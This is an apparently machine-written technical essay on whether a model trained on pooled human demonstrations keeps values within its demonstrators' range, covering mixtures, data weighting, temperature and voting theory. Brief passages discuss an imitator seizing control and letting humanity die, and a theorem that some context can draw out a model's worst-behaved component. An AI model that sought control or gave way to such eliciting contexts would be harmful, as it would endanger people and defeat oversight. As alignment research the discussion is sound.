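# Values of a model trained on pooled human demonstrations, compared with the demonstrators' values

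## What the question asks

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on records of what people did. Each record pairs a situation with an act, such as a chess position with the move a player made, or a question with the answer someone wrote. Training adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to the possible acts match, as closely as possible, how often people chose them. A person whose acts or text serve as examples is called a demonstrator. Developers usually merge the records of dozens or millions of demonstrators into a single training set, called a pool, often without labels for who did what.

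Demonstrators disagree about chess openings and about whether a kind lie is acceptable. A model trained on their pooled demonstrations has its own pattern of behaviour, and the question is how that pattern compares with theirs. Perhaps the model's values always fall somewhere among the demonstrators' values, or perhaps pooling can produce a model more honest than the most honest demonstrator, crueller than the cruellest, or with a combination of views that none of them holds. The answer depends largely on what "values" and "among" mean.

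InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from users and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, its existing language model, to predict those answers. That step is plain imitation learning, with the contractors as demonstrators. They worked under detailed written instructions, so their answers reflect OpenAI's wishes as well as their own.

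The next two training steps used rankings rather than imitation. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model on those rankings to give answers a numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, even though they were a small group that had been screened and instructed. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as a model fitted to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they distinguish those preferences from any broader notion of human values.

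### Where pools come from

The largest pools of human demonstrations are web text. For a set of small research models, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, drew on about 500 million documents containing 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An automatic classifier graded every document from safe to very harmful, and the documents in the harmful half of the scale held 5.5% of the tokens. That figure doesn't measure the share of bad people among the writers, because one prolific writer can supply thousands of documents and a gentle novelist may write a convincing murderer. The novelist demonstrates how to write a murderer's speeches, and a model that imitates novelists well will write them too.

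A language model trained only to predict text of this kind is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. They gave one base model the opening of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model continued the story by having the man write a lukewarm reference. That is a plausible prediction about such a man, and it would be odd to treat it as the model's own policy on references.

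Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists its usual components: more imitation, but of selected conversations; reinforcement learning on a score fitted to human feedback; and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. InstructGPT's three steps were an early version of this process. Since only some of the components are imitation, a theorem about imitators applies much better to a base model than to the assistant most people use.

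Recorded games make cleaner pools of demonstrations than web text does. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human games from Lichess, a free chess site, using an archive of roughly a billion games played in 2023. Each player is a demonstrator with a rating, so the researchers could leave out everyone above a chosen rating and know how strong the best remaining demonstrator was. Nobody has a comparable rating for the honesty of web authors.

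Robots can also learn from human demonstrations, in which an operator steers the machine through a task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, count these demonstrations among the main sources of experience for robot learning, along with simulation and the robot's own attempts. Research on demonstrators of mixed skill tends to assume that there is one best way to act and that departures from it are mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for example, aims to recover the optimal behaviour from demonstrators whose expertise is unequal and unknown. Assuming one best way to act does little harm when the task is stacking cups, but when people disagree about morals, it presupposes an answer to the question they disagree about.

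Developers also filter demonstrations. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted on Greenspun's blog (2023), Tesla trained a driving system on video from its customers' cars, using only clips in which human graders judged that the driver had handled the situation well. A model that copied these clips perfectly could drive better than any of the customers does on an ordinary day, because the clips leave out their worse driving. Comparing a model with "the demonstrators" therefore requires specifying whether the comparison covers all their conduct or only the conduct in the training set. The comparisons below cover only the conduct in the training set, unless stated otherwise.

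### Three things called values

Suppose a researcher discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. She can report them, or hide them so that patients keep the drug. (Minder and colleagues tested their models on this dilemma, with an AI in the researcher's place.) Her "values" might mean her pattern of choices, that is, how likely she is to report in this case and in many others like it. The word might also mean the goal that would explain the pattern, or the attitude she states when a survey asks whether concealing fraud is ever right.

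A demonstrator's values may not be clear from her choices, and they may differ from the values she states in a survey. Someone who reports fraud nine times in ten may care about truth, about patients a bad drug would harm, or mainly about her own career, and her choices alone may not show which. Her survey answer may match none of these motives.

Imitation trains a model directly to reproduce the pattern of people's choices. For each example, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the act the person took, and adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. No term in that penalty refers to a goal. A goal-like mechanism might still form inside the model if it helped prediction, but it would be a by-product. Reward inference is a separate method that estimates the goal that would explain people's choices. The scoring model in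 InstructGPT's second step falls into this category.

Stated attitudes are a more awkward case. A language model learns the sentence "lying is always wrong" as it learns any other writing, by how often people write it in a given context. It also learns how often people in transcripts and stories tell lies. The penalty does not depend on whether the stated attitude matches the behavior. In people the two often conflict, and a faithful imitator would copy that hypocrisy.

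Published measurements of a model's values mix these senses more than their labels suggest. Minder and colleagues condensed the probabilities their models gave to each option in a large set of dilemmas into a ranking of 16 values. The values have names that sound like goals, such as Truthfulness and Care, but the ranking summarises the models' choices.

### Three ranges

"Among the demonstrators' values" needs the same care. The narrowest reading concerns one act in one situation. If demonstrator $i$ takes act $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$, the choice range for that act is the interval

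$$\left[\min_i \pi_i(a \mid s),\ \max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)\right].$$

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) gives an example in which two people take the same action with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Ordinary imitation of the two gives 0.6, because an exact imitator averages its demonstrators according to how many examples each supplies. The model's probability therefore falls within the demonstrators' choice range, 0.4 to 0.8. For a great many acts, a pool the size of the web includes someone who would almost certainly do them and someone who almost certainly would not. The choice range for such a pool will therefore often be much wider, and falling within it then guarantees little about how the model will act.

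On a second reading, the question is about average scores on a fixed measure across many situations. The measure could be the share of honest answers on a set list of questions. Each demonstrator gets an average score, and the score range runs from the lowest of these to the highest. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores above every one of its demonstrators. They had chess in mind, but their definition covers any rule that assigns numbers to acts, including one that scores honesty.

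A model can be inside every choice range and still outside the score range. For example, an accountant might be honest 90% of the time about money and 30% of the time about health, and a doctor the reverse. On a test divided equally between the two subjects, both average 60%, so the score range is a single point. If each wrote nine tenths of the examples on the subject where they are more honest, an exact imitator would be honest with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ on money, and the same on health. Both figures lie between 30% and 90%, but the model's average of 84% is far above the 60% that each person scores. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding effect for factual knowledge "skill selection". Lawyers comment on law more than other people do, for instance, so the pool is more reliable on each topic than its members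 are across all topics. It is much less obvious whether people also write most about the subjects where they behave best. If they write most about the subjects where they behave worst, the same arithmetic puts the model below the score range.

The reverse can also happen. If both people were honest 60% of the time about money and 60% of the time about health, a model that was always honest about money but honest about health only 20% of the time would match their overall average and still fall outside the choice range on both subjects.

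The third reading concerns profiles. A profile is one person's combination of answers across many questions, and the profile range is the set of combinations that at least one demonstrator holds. An example shows why the profile range needs its own name. Three demonstrators answer questions about a particular lie, and each supplies a third of the training examples for every question.

| | P: this lie would prevent serious harm | Q: preventing serious harm justifies lying | R: this lie is right |
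|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chi | no | yes | no |

By stipulation, the right answer to R is yes exactly when the right answers to P and Q are both yes. All three people follow this rule. Ben accepts the facts but rejects the principle, Chi does the opposite, and both conclude that the lie is wrong.

Suppose a model answers yes to P, yes to Q and no to R. Two of the three demonstrators agree with each answer. Each answer is within the choice range, which runs from 0 to 1 because at least one demonstrator says yes and at least one says no to every question. If the score counts yes answers, the model's score of two is also within the score range, since Ana scores three and Ben and Chi score one each. But no demonstrator gives this combination of answers, and the combination is inconsistent because R follows from P and Q.

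These worries have some basis in a hypothesis, described by Minder and colleagues, that post-training builds the assistant out of "fragments of many speakers' personas", with no single speaker as its source. Each fragment would then come from a person, even if the whole did not. Still, the profile range is a very demanding standard. With a few hundred questions, almost everyone's combination of answers is unique, so an ordinary newcomer would fall outside it too. The contradiction in the example model should worry us more than its novelty.

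Where a model falls also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how answers are drawn from it. At temperature 1, answers are sampled from the learned probabilities unchanged, so a model that has learned a two-thirds chance of yes answers yes about two times in three. At temperatures near 0 it answers yes every time, which is close to a majority vote among the demonstrators. The same trained model can therefore be inside a range at one temperature and outside it at another.

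### What depends on the answer

If the range holds, the model's values will be no better than those of the best demonstrators and no worse than those of the worst. Plain imitation would then not produce a model with better moral judgement than any of the people it learned from. The lower limit is less reassuring the worse the worst demonstrators are.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) supports the claim in its title by pointing out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and training strongly discourages poor imitation. This is an argument from what this report calls the choice range. If every demonstrator gives an act almost no probability, a good imitator will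 too.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects to a related argument, that imitation would at least keep a model's abilities at the human level. Developers train on nearly everything people have written, so the model can draw on broader knowledge than any individual has, and it can search and act much faster. The objection as stated is about ability, and a model could know more than any person and still treat lies as people do. But it also weakens the case for a floor on the model's values, because some human restraint probably comes from lack of means. A model with abilities that no demonstrator had will face choices that no demonstrator faced, and the pool contains no recorded behaviour from which to infer a range for those choices.

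## An exact imitator is a weighted mixture of its demonstrators

An exact imitator is an idealised model that has unlimited examples from the pool, can represent any pattern of probabilities, and has been trained until its average penalty is as low as possible. No real model meets these conditions, but they let us work out exactly what pooling does, and real models are easier to understand once we see how they differ from this case.

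Take one situation $s$, and let $w_i(s)$ be the share of the pool's examples of that situation that demonstrator $i$ supplies. Among all the examples of $s$, act $a$ then turns up with frequency

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s).$$

This distribution is the mixture. It is what results from picking a demonstrator at random, with chances equal to the weights, and acting as that person would. Now suppose the model gives each act the probability $q(a \mid s)$. Its penalty on an example is $-\log q$ of the act the person took, so its average penalty in this situation is

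$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\log q(a \mid s) \;=\; H(\bar\pi) + D(\bar\pi \,\|\, q).$$

The term $H(\bar\pi)$, the entropy of the mixture, measures how unpredictable the demonstrators' acts are, and training can't change it. The term $D(\bar\pi \,\|\, q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the mixture and the model. It is zero when $q$ equals the mixture for every act and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest only when they are equal.

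If the two people who take an action with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 supply equal shares of the examples, a model that gives the action probability 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.673 (using natural logarithms). The average penalty would be 0.778 for a model that copied the 0.8 person perfectly and 0.754 for one that copied the 0.4 person perfectly. Training therefore moves the model toward 0.6 and away from copying either person.

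### Bounds on scores and on single acts

Suppose a measure of values assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each act in each situation, for instance 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. The average score of any pattern of behaviour $\pi$ on a test is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a),$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the test presents situation $s$. The probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ enter this formula only by multiplication and addition. If each demonstrator's weight is the same in every situation, we can therefore put the mixture into the formula and pull the weights out to the front:

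$$R(\bar\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, R(\pi_i).$$

At temperature 1 and with fixed weights, an exact imitator's score is a weighted average of its demonstrators' scores, so it can't be higher than the best demonstrator's score or lower than the worst demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues prove the upper bound for equally weighted demonstrators in the paper that introduced the term "transcendence". The same algebra gives the lower bound, and both bounds also hold for unequal weights, as long as the weights are fixed. The result doesn't hold at lower temperatures, because the model then no longer samples from the mixture.

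The model usually falls well inside its demonstrators' range. If one demonstrator is honest 95% of the time, nine others are honest 55% of the time, and all ten supply equal shares, the model is honest 59% of the time. It can match the best demonstrator only if every demonstrator with nonzero weight is equally good. A few very good demonstrators are therefore not enough to make the model very good, though the same averaging also dilutes the influence of very bad ones.

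The proof covers any score that is an average over acts. It doesn't apply to a measure like "consistency across a hundred answers", which depends on how the answers relate to one another. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to text in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of the sources it was trained on, score every sentence from −1 to +1 on a trait such as politeness, and divide the sources into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved group. The model's average score then falls between the averages of the two groups.

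Some worries are about a single terrible act more than about averages. For these there is a pair of bounds that hold in every situation, whether or not the weights are constant:

$$w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\le\; \bar\pi(a \mid s) \;\le\; \max_j \pi_j(a \mid s).$$

Here $a$ can be one act or a whole class of acts, such as every answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The upper bound is the top of the choice range, so if no demonstrator would ever do something in a given situation, an exact imitator won't either. Cohen and Hutter's argument about human extinction depends on this. A trained network only approximates the mixture, so it might still do such things, but rarely. How rarely depends on the size of the learning error.

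The mixture also sets a lower bound on how often the model gives bad answers. If one contributor supplies 0.1% of the examples about medication and recommends a dangerous dose half the time, the model will recommend a dangerous dose in at least one of every 2,000 answers on average, however careful the other contributors are. A service that answers a million such questions should expect at least 500 dangerous recommendations. Adding good demonstrators lowers this number, but only removing the bad examples brings it to zero.

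For rare acts in a very large pool, the weights are far more informative than the upper bound. If one person in a pool of a million would certainly commit some atrocity and nobody else would, the upper bound is 1. But if that person's weight is one in a million, the model's probability of committing the atrocity is also one in a million.

### The same lottery in voting theory

Picking a person at random and doing what that person wants is a procedure with a history. Voting theorists call it random dictatorship: everyone fills in a ballot, someone draws one ballot from a hat, and its first choice wins. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied all the ways of turning people's rankings into probabilities for the alternatives. He asked which of them never reward a voter for misstating her preferences. If a scheme has that property, if there are at least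 three alternatives, and if an alternative never wins when everyone ranks some other one above it, then the scheme must be a lottery over dictators with fixed chances. (Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.)

An exact imitator with fixed weights works much like drawing a ballot from a hat, with examples in place of ballots, and some of the theory carries over. For a given weight, a demonstrator who wants to influence the model can do no better than to demonstrate the act she most wants it to take. But she can also raise her weight by writing more examples, whereas each voter puts in only one ballot.

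Gibbard introduced drawing a ballot as an "unattractive" example and called mixtures of this general kind "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". One defect that matters for a model of pooled values is that a mixture can miss a compromise everyone would prefer. Suppose two people disagree about how to treat a colleague's mistake. One always corrects it in public and the other always keeps quiet. Each values their own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a private word with the colleague at 0.8. An equal mixture of the two corrects the colleague in public half the time and keeps quiet the other half, which is worth an average of 0.5 to each person. Both would prefer a model that always chose the private word, but the mixture never does. An exact imitator reproduces a disagreement in its original proportions, and it makes only those compromises that some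 demonstrator also made.

### What sets the weights

Training penalizes mismatches on each example, regardless of who gave it. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) formalize this for robots in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. A person might teach a robot arm both to open a drawer and to move a slider, but give many more demonstrations of the drawer. The total penalty is then the sum of the robot's mismatches on the two behaviours, each weighted by that behaviour's share of the data. An exact imitator could still fit both perfectly, since the drawer and the slider are different situations, but a network of limited capacity tends to do the common behaviour well and the rare one badly. When two demonstrators disagree about the same situation, their shares of the data affect even an exact imitator, because those shares are the weights in the mixture.

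People contribute very unequal amounts of online writing. *Voices from the Frontier* (2024), a study of the OpenAI Developer Forum, counted 25,403 posts by the 75 users at the forum's highest trust level and 37,156 posts by the 26,998 users at the lowest, or about 339 posts per person compared with 1.4. In a pool made from that forum, with each post counted once, an average user at the highest level would have about as much weight as 250 at the lowest. People who write long posts would gain still more weight, because language models are penalized for their errors on every token. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about 48% of users had posted only one answer, according to *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 227,702 people had written 1.6 million of the fact-checking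 notes on X, and that a small number of them wrote a large share.

When a writer's text is copied, the writer's weight in the mixture grows, even if they write nothing more. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that one 61-word passage occurs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Developers now remove copies aggressively, but near-copies and paraphrased templates survive, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026).

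Some repetition is deliberate. The Pile, another large collection, contains some 139 million documents that have at least one exact copy, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) attributes this to the decision by The Pile's makers to oversample certain sources. The developers of the language model K2-V2 treated the number of copies as a rough sign of quality. They counted a web document with two to five copies three times, and one with more than a thousand copies ten times (*K2-V2*, 2025). A document in the second group therefore has ten times the weight of a page that nobody copied, but in the raw web data it would have more than a thousand times the weight. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, repeated text more often the higher its estimated quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this worked better than keeping only the highest-rated text and repeating all of it equally.

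Quality estimates come from filters, which favour some writers over others. A common kind scores each page by its resemblance to a reference collection that developers consider good, as *AboutMe* (2024) explains. Other filters among the 16 that *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluates predict how toxic a text is, or ask a language model to grade it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 on articles from American high-school newspapers, using postcodes to match them to census data. The filter favoured larger schools and schools in urban areas, in places with more educated residents and more expensive homes. People's moral and political views vary with education and with where they live, so a filter for prose style probably also shifts the weights on values. The newspaper study doesn't show by how much.

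A filter can change how the pool represents a demonstrator as well as how much weight she gets. If a toxicity filter deletes the worst tenth of her posts, her weight falls slightly and the remaining posts make her seem milder than she is. Tesla's selected clips similarly left out its customers' worse driving.

### Weights that change with the subject

The proof that the model stays inside the score range assumed constant weights, but real weights are rarely constant. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption by letting the probability that each demonstrator produced an example depend on the situation.

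Take the accountant and the doctor again, each honest 90% of the time on their better subject, 30% on the other and 60% overall, but with a less extreme imbalance in what they write about. If each supplies 80% of the examples on the subject where they are more honest, the model's honesty on each subject is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

If each supplies 80% of the examples on the subject where they are less honest, it is

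$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

The demonstrators and their conduct are the same in both cases, and only the amounts they wrote differ. Yet one model is much more honest on average than either person, and the other is much less honest. If a share $\lambda$ of the examples on each subject comes from the better person on that subject, the model scores $0.3 + 0.6\lambda$. Both people score 0.6, so the model stays within the range of their scores only when $\lambda$ is one half.

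Most pairs of people don't have equal averages, so it helps to have the general formula. Write $r_A(s)$ and $r_B(s)$ for the average scores of two demonstrators in situation $s$, $w_A(s)$ and $w_B(s)$ for their weights there, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ for their averages over the whole test. Since the two weights add up to 1, the model's score works out as

$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{R_A + R_B}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_A(s) - r_B(s))\,(w_A(s) - w_B(s))\big],$$

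where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the test's situations. The quantity inside the brackets is positive where the better-behaved person also writes more, and negative where the worse-behaved person writes more. Abreu and colleagues prove that its average must be positive if the model is to beat both demonstrators. By the same reasoning it must be negative if the model is to fall below both.

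A positive average isn't enough for the model to beat both demonstrators. Suppose A is honest 90% of the time on both subjects, B is honest 30% of the time on both, and A supplies 80% of the examples on each. The average in the formula is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, the same as when the accountant and the doctor each wrote mostly about their better subject. The model again scores 0.78, but this time the best demonstrator, A, scores 0.9. To beat both demonstrators, the model needs the average in the brackets to be larger than the gap between $R_A$ and $R_B$. It can therefore easily score outside the demonstrators' range when they are about equally good overall but good at different things, but this is hard when some are better people than others.

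In each situation, the model's score still lies between the worst and best demonstrators' scores. Its overall score therefore can't be higher than that of a team that sends every question to the member who handles it best, or lower than that of a team that sends every question to the member who handles it worst. For the accountant and the doctor, the upper limit is 0.9 and the lower limit is 0.3.

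Experts write about what they know, but people who behave better could write either more or less than others. A man who sells a fake cure writes about it constantly, while his honest neighbours, who know it doesn't work, never mention it, so the pooled writing on that subject is much less honest than the people in the pool. But people who care a great deal about a cause often write most of the careful material on it. I don't know of measurements that would settle which pattern is more common across the web, and it may vary by subject.

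### One speaker per answer or one speaker per conversation

The bounds so far concern one act at a time. Values also have to be consistent with one another, and when judging consistency, it matters a great deal whether a model's answers come from separate conversations or a single one.

Ana, Ben and Chi each supply a third of the examples. Suppose someone asks the model about P (the lie would prevent serious harm), Q (preventing serious harm justifies lying) and R (the lie is right), each in a fresh conversation. Each answer amounts to picking one of the three people at random and answering as they would, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ equally likely ways to pick people for the three answers.

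| P | Q | R | Draws out of 27 | Who holds this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | Ana |
| yes | no | no | 4 | Ben |
| no | yes | no | 4 | Chi |
| yes | yes | no | 8 | nobody |
| the four other combinations | | | 7 | nobody |

In 15 of the 27 cases, the model gives a combination of answers that none of the three demonstrators holds. In 2 of those 15 it answers no to everything, which is consistent and would be a sensible position for a fourth person. In the other 13 it contradicts the rule that all three demonstrators follow. These 13 include the most common result across all 27 cases, in which the model accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion.

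Within one conversation the outcome can be quite different, because the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. If it answers yes to P, the speaker must be Ana or Ben, with equal probability. If it then answers yes to Q, only Ana fits, so it answers yes to R. If it answers no to Q, only Ben fits, so it answers no to R. If it answers no to P, only Chi fits. The contradictions disappear because every conversation ends with one person's complete set of answers, and each person's set appears a third of the time.

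This is Bayesian updating on who is speaking. Let $h$ stand for the conversation so far and $\pi_i(h)$ for the probability that demonstrator $i$ would have produced it. Among all the stretches of the pool that begin with $h$, the share that comes from demonstrator $i$ is

$$w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\,\pi_i(h)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(h)}.$$

An exact imitator continues $h$ with these new weights because they are the frequencies in the pool, whether or not anything inside the imitator resembles a guess about the speaker. This requires the pool to contain records in which one person answers several questions. If every answer stood alone and unsigned, the imitator could not learn which answers go together.

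The weights can change very quickly. Suppose nurses wrote 1% of a pool, and a nurse is 50 times as likely as anyone else to use a certain abbreviation. One use of it raises the weight on nurses from 1% to about 34%. A second abbreviation, equally distinctive but unrelated to the first, raises it to about 96%. The model's behavior in a conversation may therefore depend little on the weights in the pool as a whole.

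Some evidence suggests that trained networks can detect who produced an example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three language-understanding datasets in which a few hired workers had written most of the examples. Models could identify the most productive writers from their text, and they performed better when given the writer's identity with each example. They often did badly on examples by writers missing from the training set. Zhang and colleagues plotted the internal states of one of their chess models and concluded that these reflected the players' identities. That evidence is weaker because it relies on interpreting a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional states.

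Wolf and colleagues prove that the same mechanism can bring out bad behavior. If a badly behaved component of a language model has any nonzero weight, however small, and is distinct enough from the rest, then some context makes the whole model behave about as badly as that component. The theorem depends on the model really dividing into such components. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract them from a trained model, so their experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins.

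An exact imitator stays within the choice range even in a context of this sort, because its next act is still a weighted average of what the demonstrators would do at that point in the conversation. But the context can move the model a long way from the middle of the range towards one end, and the average score over ordinary questions doesn't show this. If a company measured its model at 59% honest, that score would depend on how the demonstrators were weighted on the company's own test questions, and a different set of conversations could weight them differently.

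### When the model averages the acts themselves

Everything so far assumed that the model learns a probability for each possible act. When acts are numbers, such as the angle of a steering wheel, engineers often use a simpler design. The model outputs a single number, and training minimises the square of the difference between that number and what the person did. For a given situation, the average squared error of an output $q$ is

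$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - q)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + (\bar a - q)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the demonstrators' average act and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the spread of their acts, which training can't affect. The best output is the average act. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and half steer right. Their average is to go straight ahead, and the model drives into the obstacle, which not one of them would have done.

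This breaks the upper bound on single acts about as badly as possible, because the model goes straight with probability one, while no demonstrator ever does. The model is "among" its demonstrators only in the sense that its steering angle lies between the leftmost and rightmost angles they chose.

*Behavior Transformers* (2022) points out that training on squared error is equivalent to training on the ordinary penalty if the model can only represent a single bell curve of probability with the same spread in every direction. The demonstrators in this example form two separate humps, which a model with one hump can't match. Imitation fails here because the model doesn't meet one of the conditions for exact imitation, that it can represent any pattern of probabilities.

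Robots make this mistake in practice. For *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, half going left and half going right. A model trained on squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *ABC* (2022) describes an experiment in which the demonstrations led from one corner of a square to one of two others. It reports that standard imitation succeeded with the demonstrations for either destination alone but failed when the two sets were combined, so the pooling caused the failure. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a model of this kind was tested on four artificial tasks with several valid routes. It averaged between the routes and failed every attempt.

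The problem arises only where people make different choices. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared several designs on a real road-following task. One was similar to the squared-error model and also output a single angle, but it was trained on the absolute size of its errors instead of their squares. At three places where a side road branched off, it swerved towards the side road 89% of the time, against 33% for a model that could represent several separate options. But over the whole route, the models that could represent several options needed no fewer human interventions. The researchers attributed this to how little of the drive required such a choice.

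A model that learns the full distribution can still behave inconsistently, as Ana, Ben and Chi illustrate. A car that draws a new demonstrator at every moment could begin a left turn and then switch to the right. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a driving model that could represent both left and right turns but behaved inconsistently in complicated city driving without a given route. A model can finish the turn it started only if its earlier actions inform its later ones, as they do in a single conversation.

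Language models choose among tokens and learn a probability for each, so they don't average acts in this way. Whether averaging is a fault depends on the question. Averaging left and right turns around an obstacle causes a crash. But if half the demonstrators would give nothing to a charity and half would give £100, a model trained on squared error gives £50. No demonstrator proposed that amount, but both camps might accept it more readily than a coin toss between their positions.

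## How sampling turns the mixture into a majority vote

The bounds on an exact imitator's scores and on its single acts assumed temperature 1, but whoever runs the model can choose another setting. At a general temperature $\tau$, it takes act $a$ with probability

$$\bar\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The formula raises each learned probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) gives the same definition in the form that software uses, where the program divides the model's raw score for each possible token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities.

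Suppose 55% of the examples answer a question with yes and 45% with no.

| Temperature | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When there are more than two possible answers, an answer can win without a majority. One with 30% support wins every time if no other answer has more. Divided opinion is common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a multi-country collection of survey questions and answers, and found that in 56.8% of the question–country pairs no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases, a model that always gives the most popular answer gives one that at least 40% of respondents didn't choose.

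Lowering the temperature can't make an exact imitator do something that no demonstrator would do, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. But it can move the model outside the choice range in other ways. If every demonstrator tells a certain lie 55% of the time, the choice range is just 55%, but at temperature 0.1 the model tells the lie 88% of the time.

A low temperature makes rare harmful acts rarer. If a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 answers at temperature 1, and every other answer in the pool is the same safe one, it recommends that dose about once in four million answers at temperature 0.5.

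Truncated sampling has a similar effect on rare acts, but it barely changes the shares of large minorities. The program keeps only the most probable tokens, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and samples from those in their original proportions. If three views have 55%, 40% and 5% of the examples and each view is a single token, the 5% view is never sampled and the other two end up with about 58% and 42%.

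Developers often sample many answers to a question and return the most frequent one, so even a model running at temperature 1 can give only the most common answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how reliably such a vote finds the model's most probable answer. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, a vote over 1,000 samples returns the 55% answer at least 99% of the time.

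### When a vote removes errors

The earlier proof that an exact imitator can't beat its best demonstrator fails at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues worked out when the model does beat that demonstrator. Their definition of temperature differs slightly from the usual one. It applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, so at temperature 1 it doesn't return the mixture. Taken literally, it would turn a 55/45 split into about 52/48, and if there were a third possible answer that no demonstrator gave, it would give that answer a probability of 23%. The two definitions agree as the temperature approaches 0, and the proofs use only that limit.

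Zhang and colleagues show in their second proposition that a model beats all its demonstrators at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, a model that always chose the most common act would beat them. Their next two propositions describe pools in which the most common act is the best one.

The simpler pool has only one demonstrator, say a chess player who has 20 legal moves in each position, one of which is best. She finds the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all 20, so she plays the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5%. A model trained on unlimited examples of her play alone would choose the best move every time at a temperature near 0, even though she misses it in most positions.

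The other pool consists of specialists. Suppose there are ten players and ten kinds of position, and each player specializes in a different kind, always finding the best move there and guessing in the other nine. In any position, one player knows the best move and nine are guessing, so the best move again makes up 14.5% of the examples and each other move 4.5%. Every player scores 14.5% on a test that covers the ten kinds equally, and the model scores 100%.

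A share of 14.5% wins only because the mistakes are spread over 19 other moves. If the nine players who don't know the answer all fell for the same tempting capture, that capture would make up 90% of the examples and the model would always play it. Abreu and colleagues note that people outside their field often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably correct them. Zhang and colleagues claim that low temperatures remove errors, but say they have no evidence that this produces solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

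In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied the mathematics of juries that decide by majority. According to the modern version of his theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the jury grows and approaches certainty. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. If the jurors are right only 40% of the time, larger juries do worse, and a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

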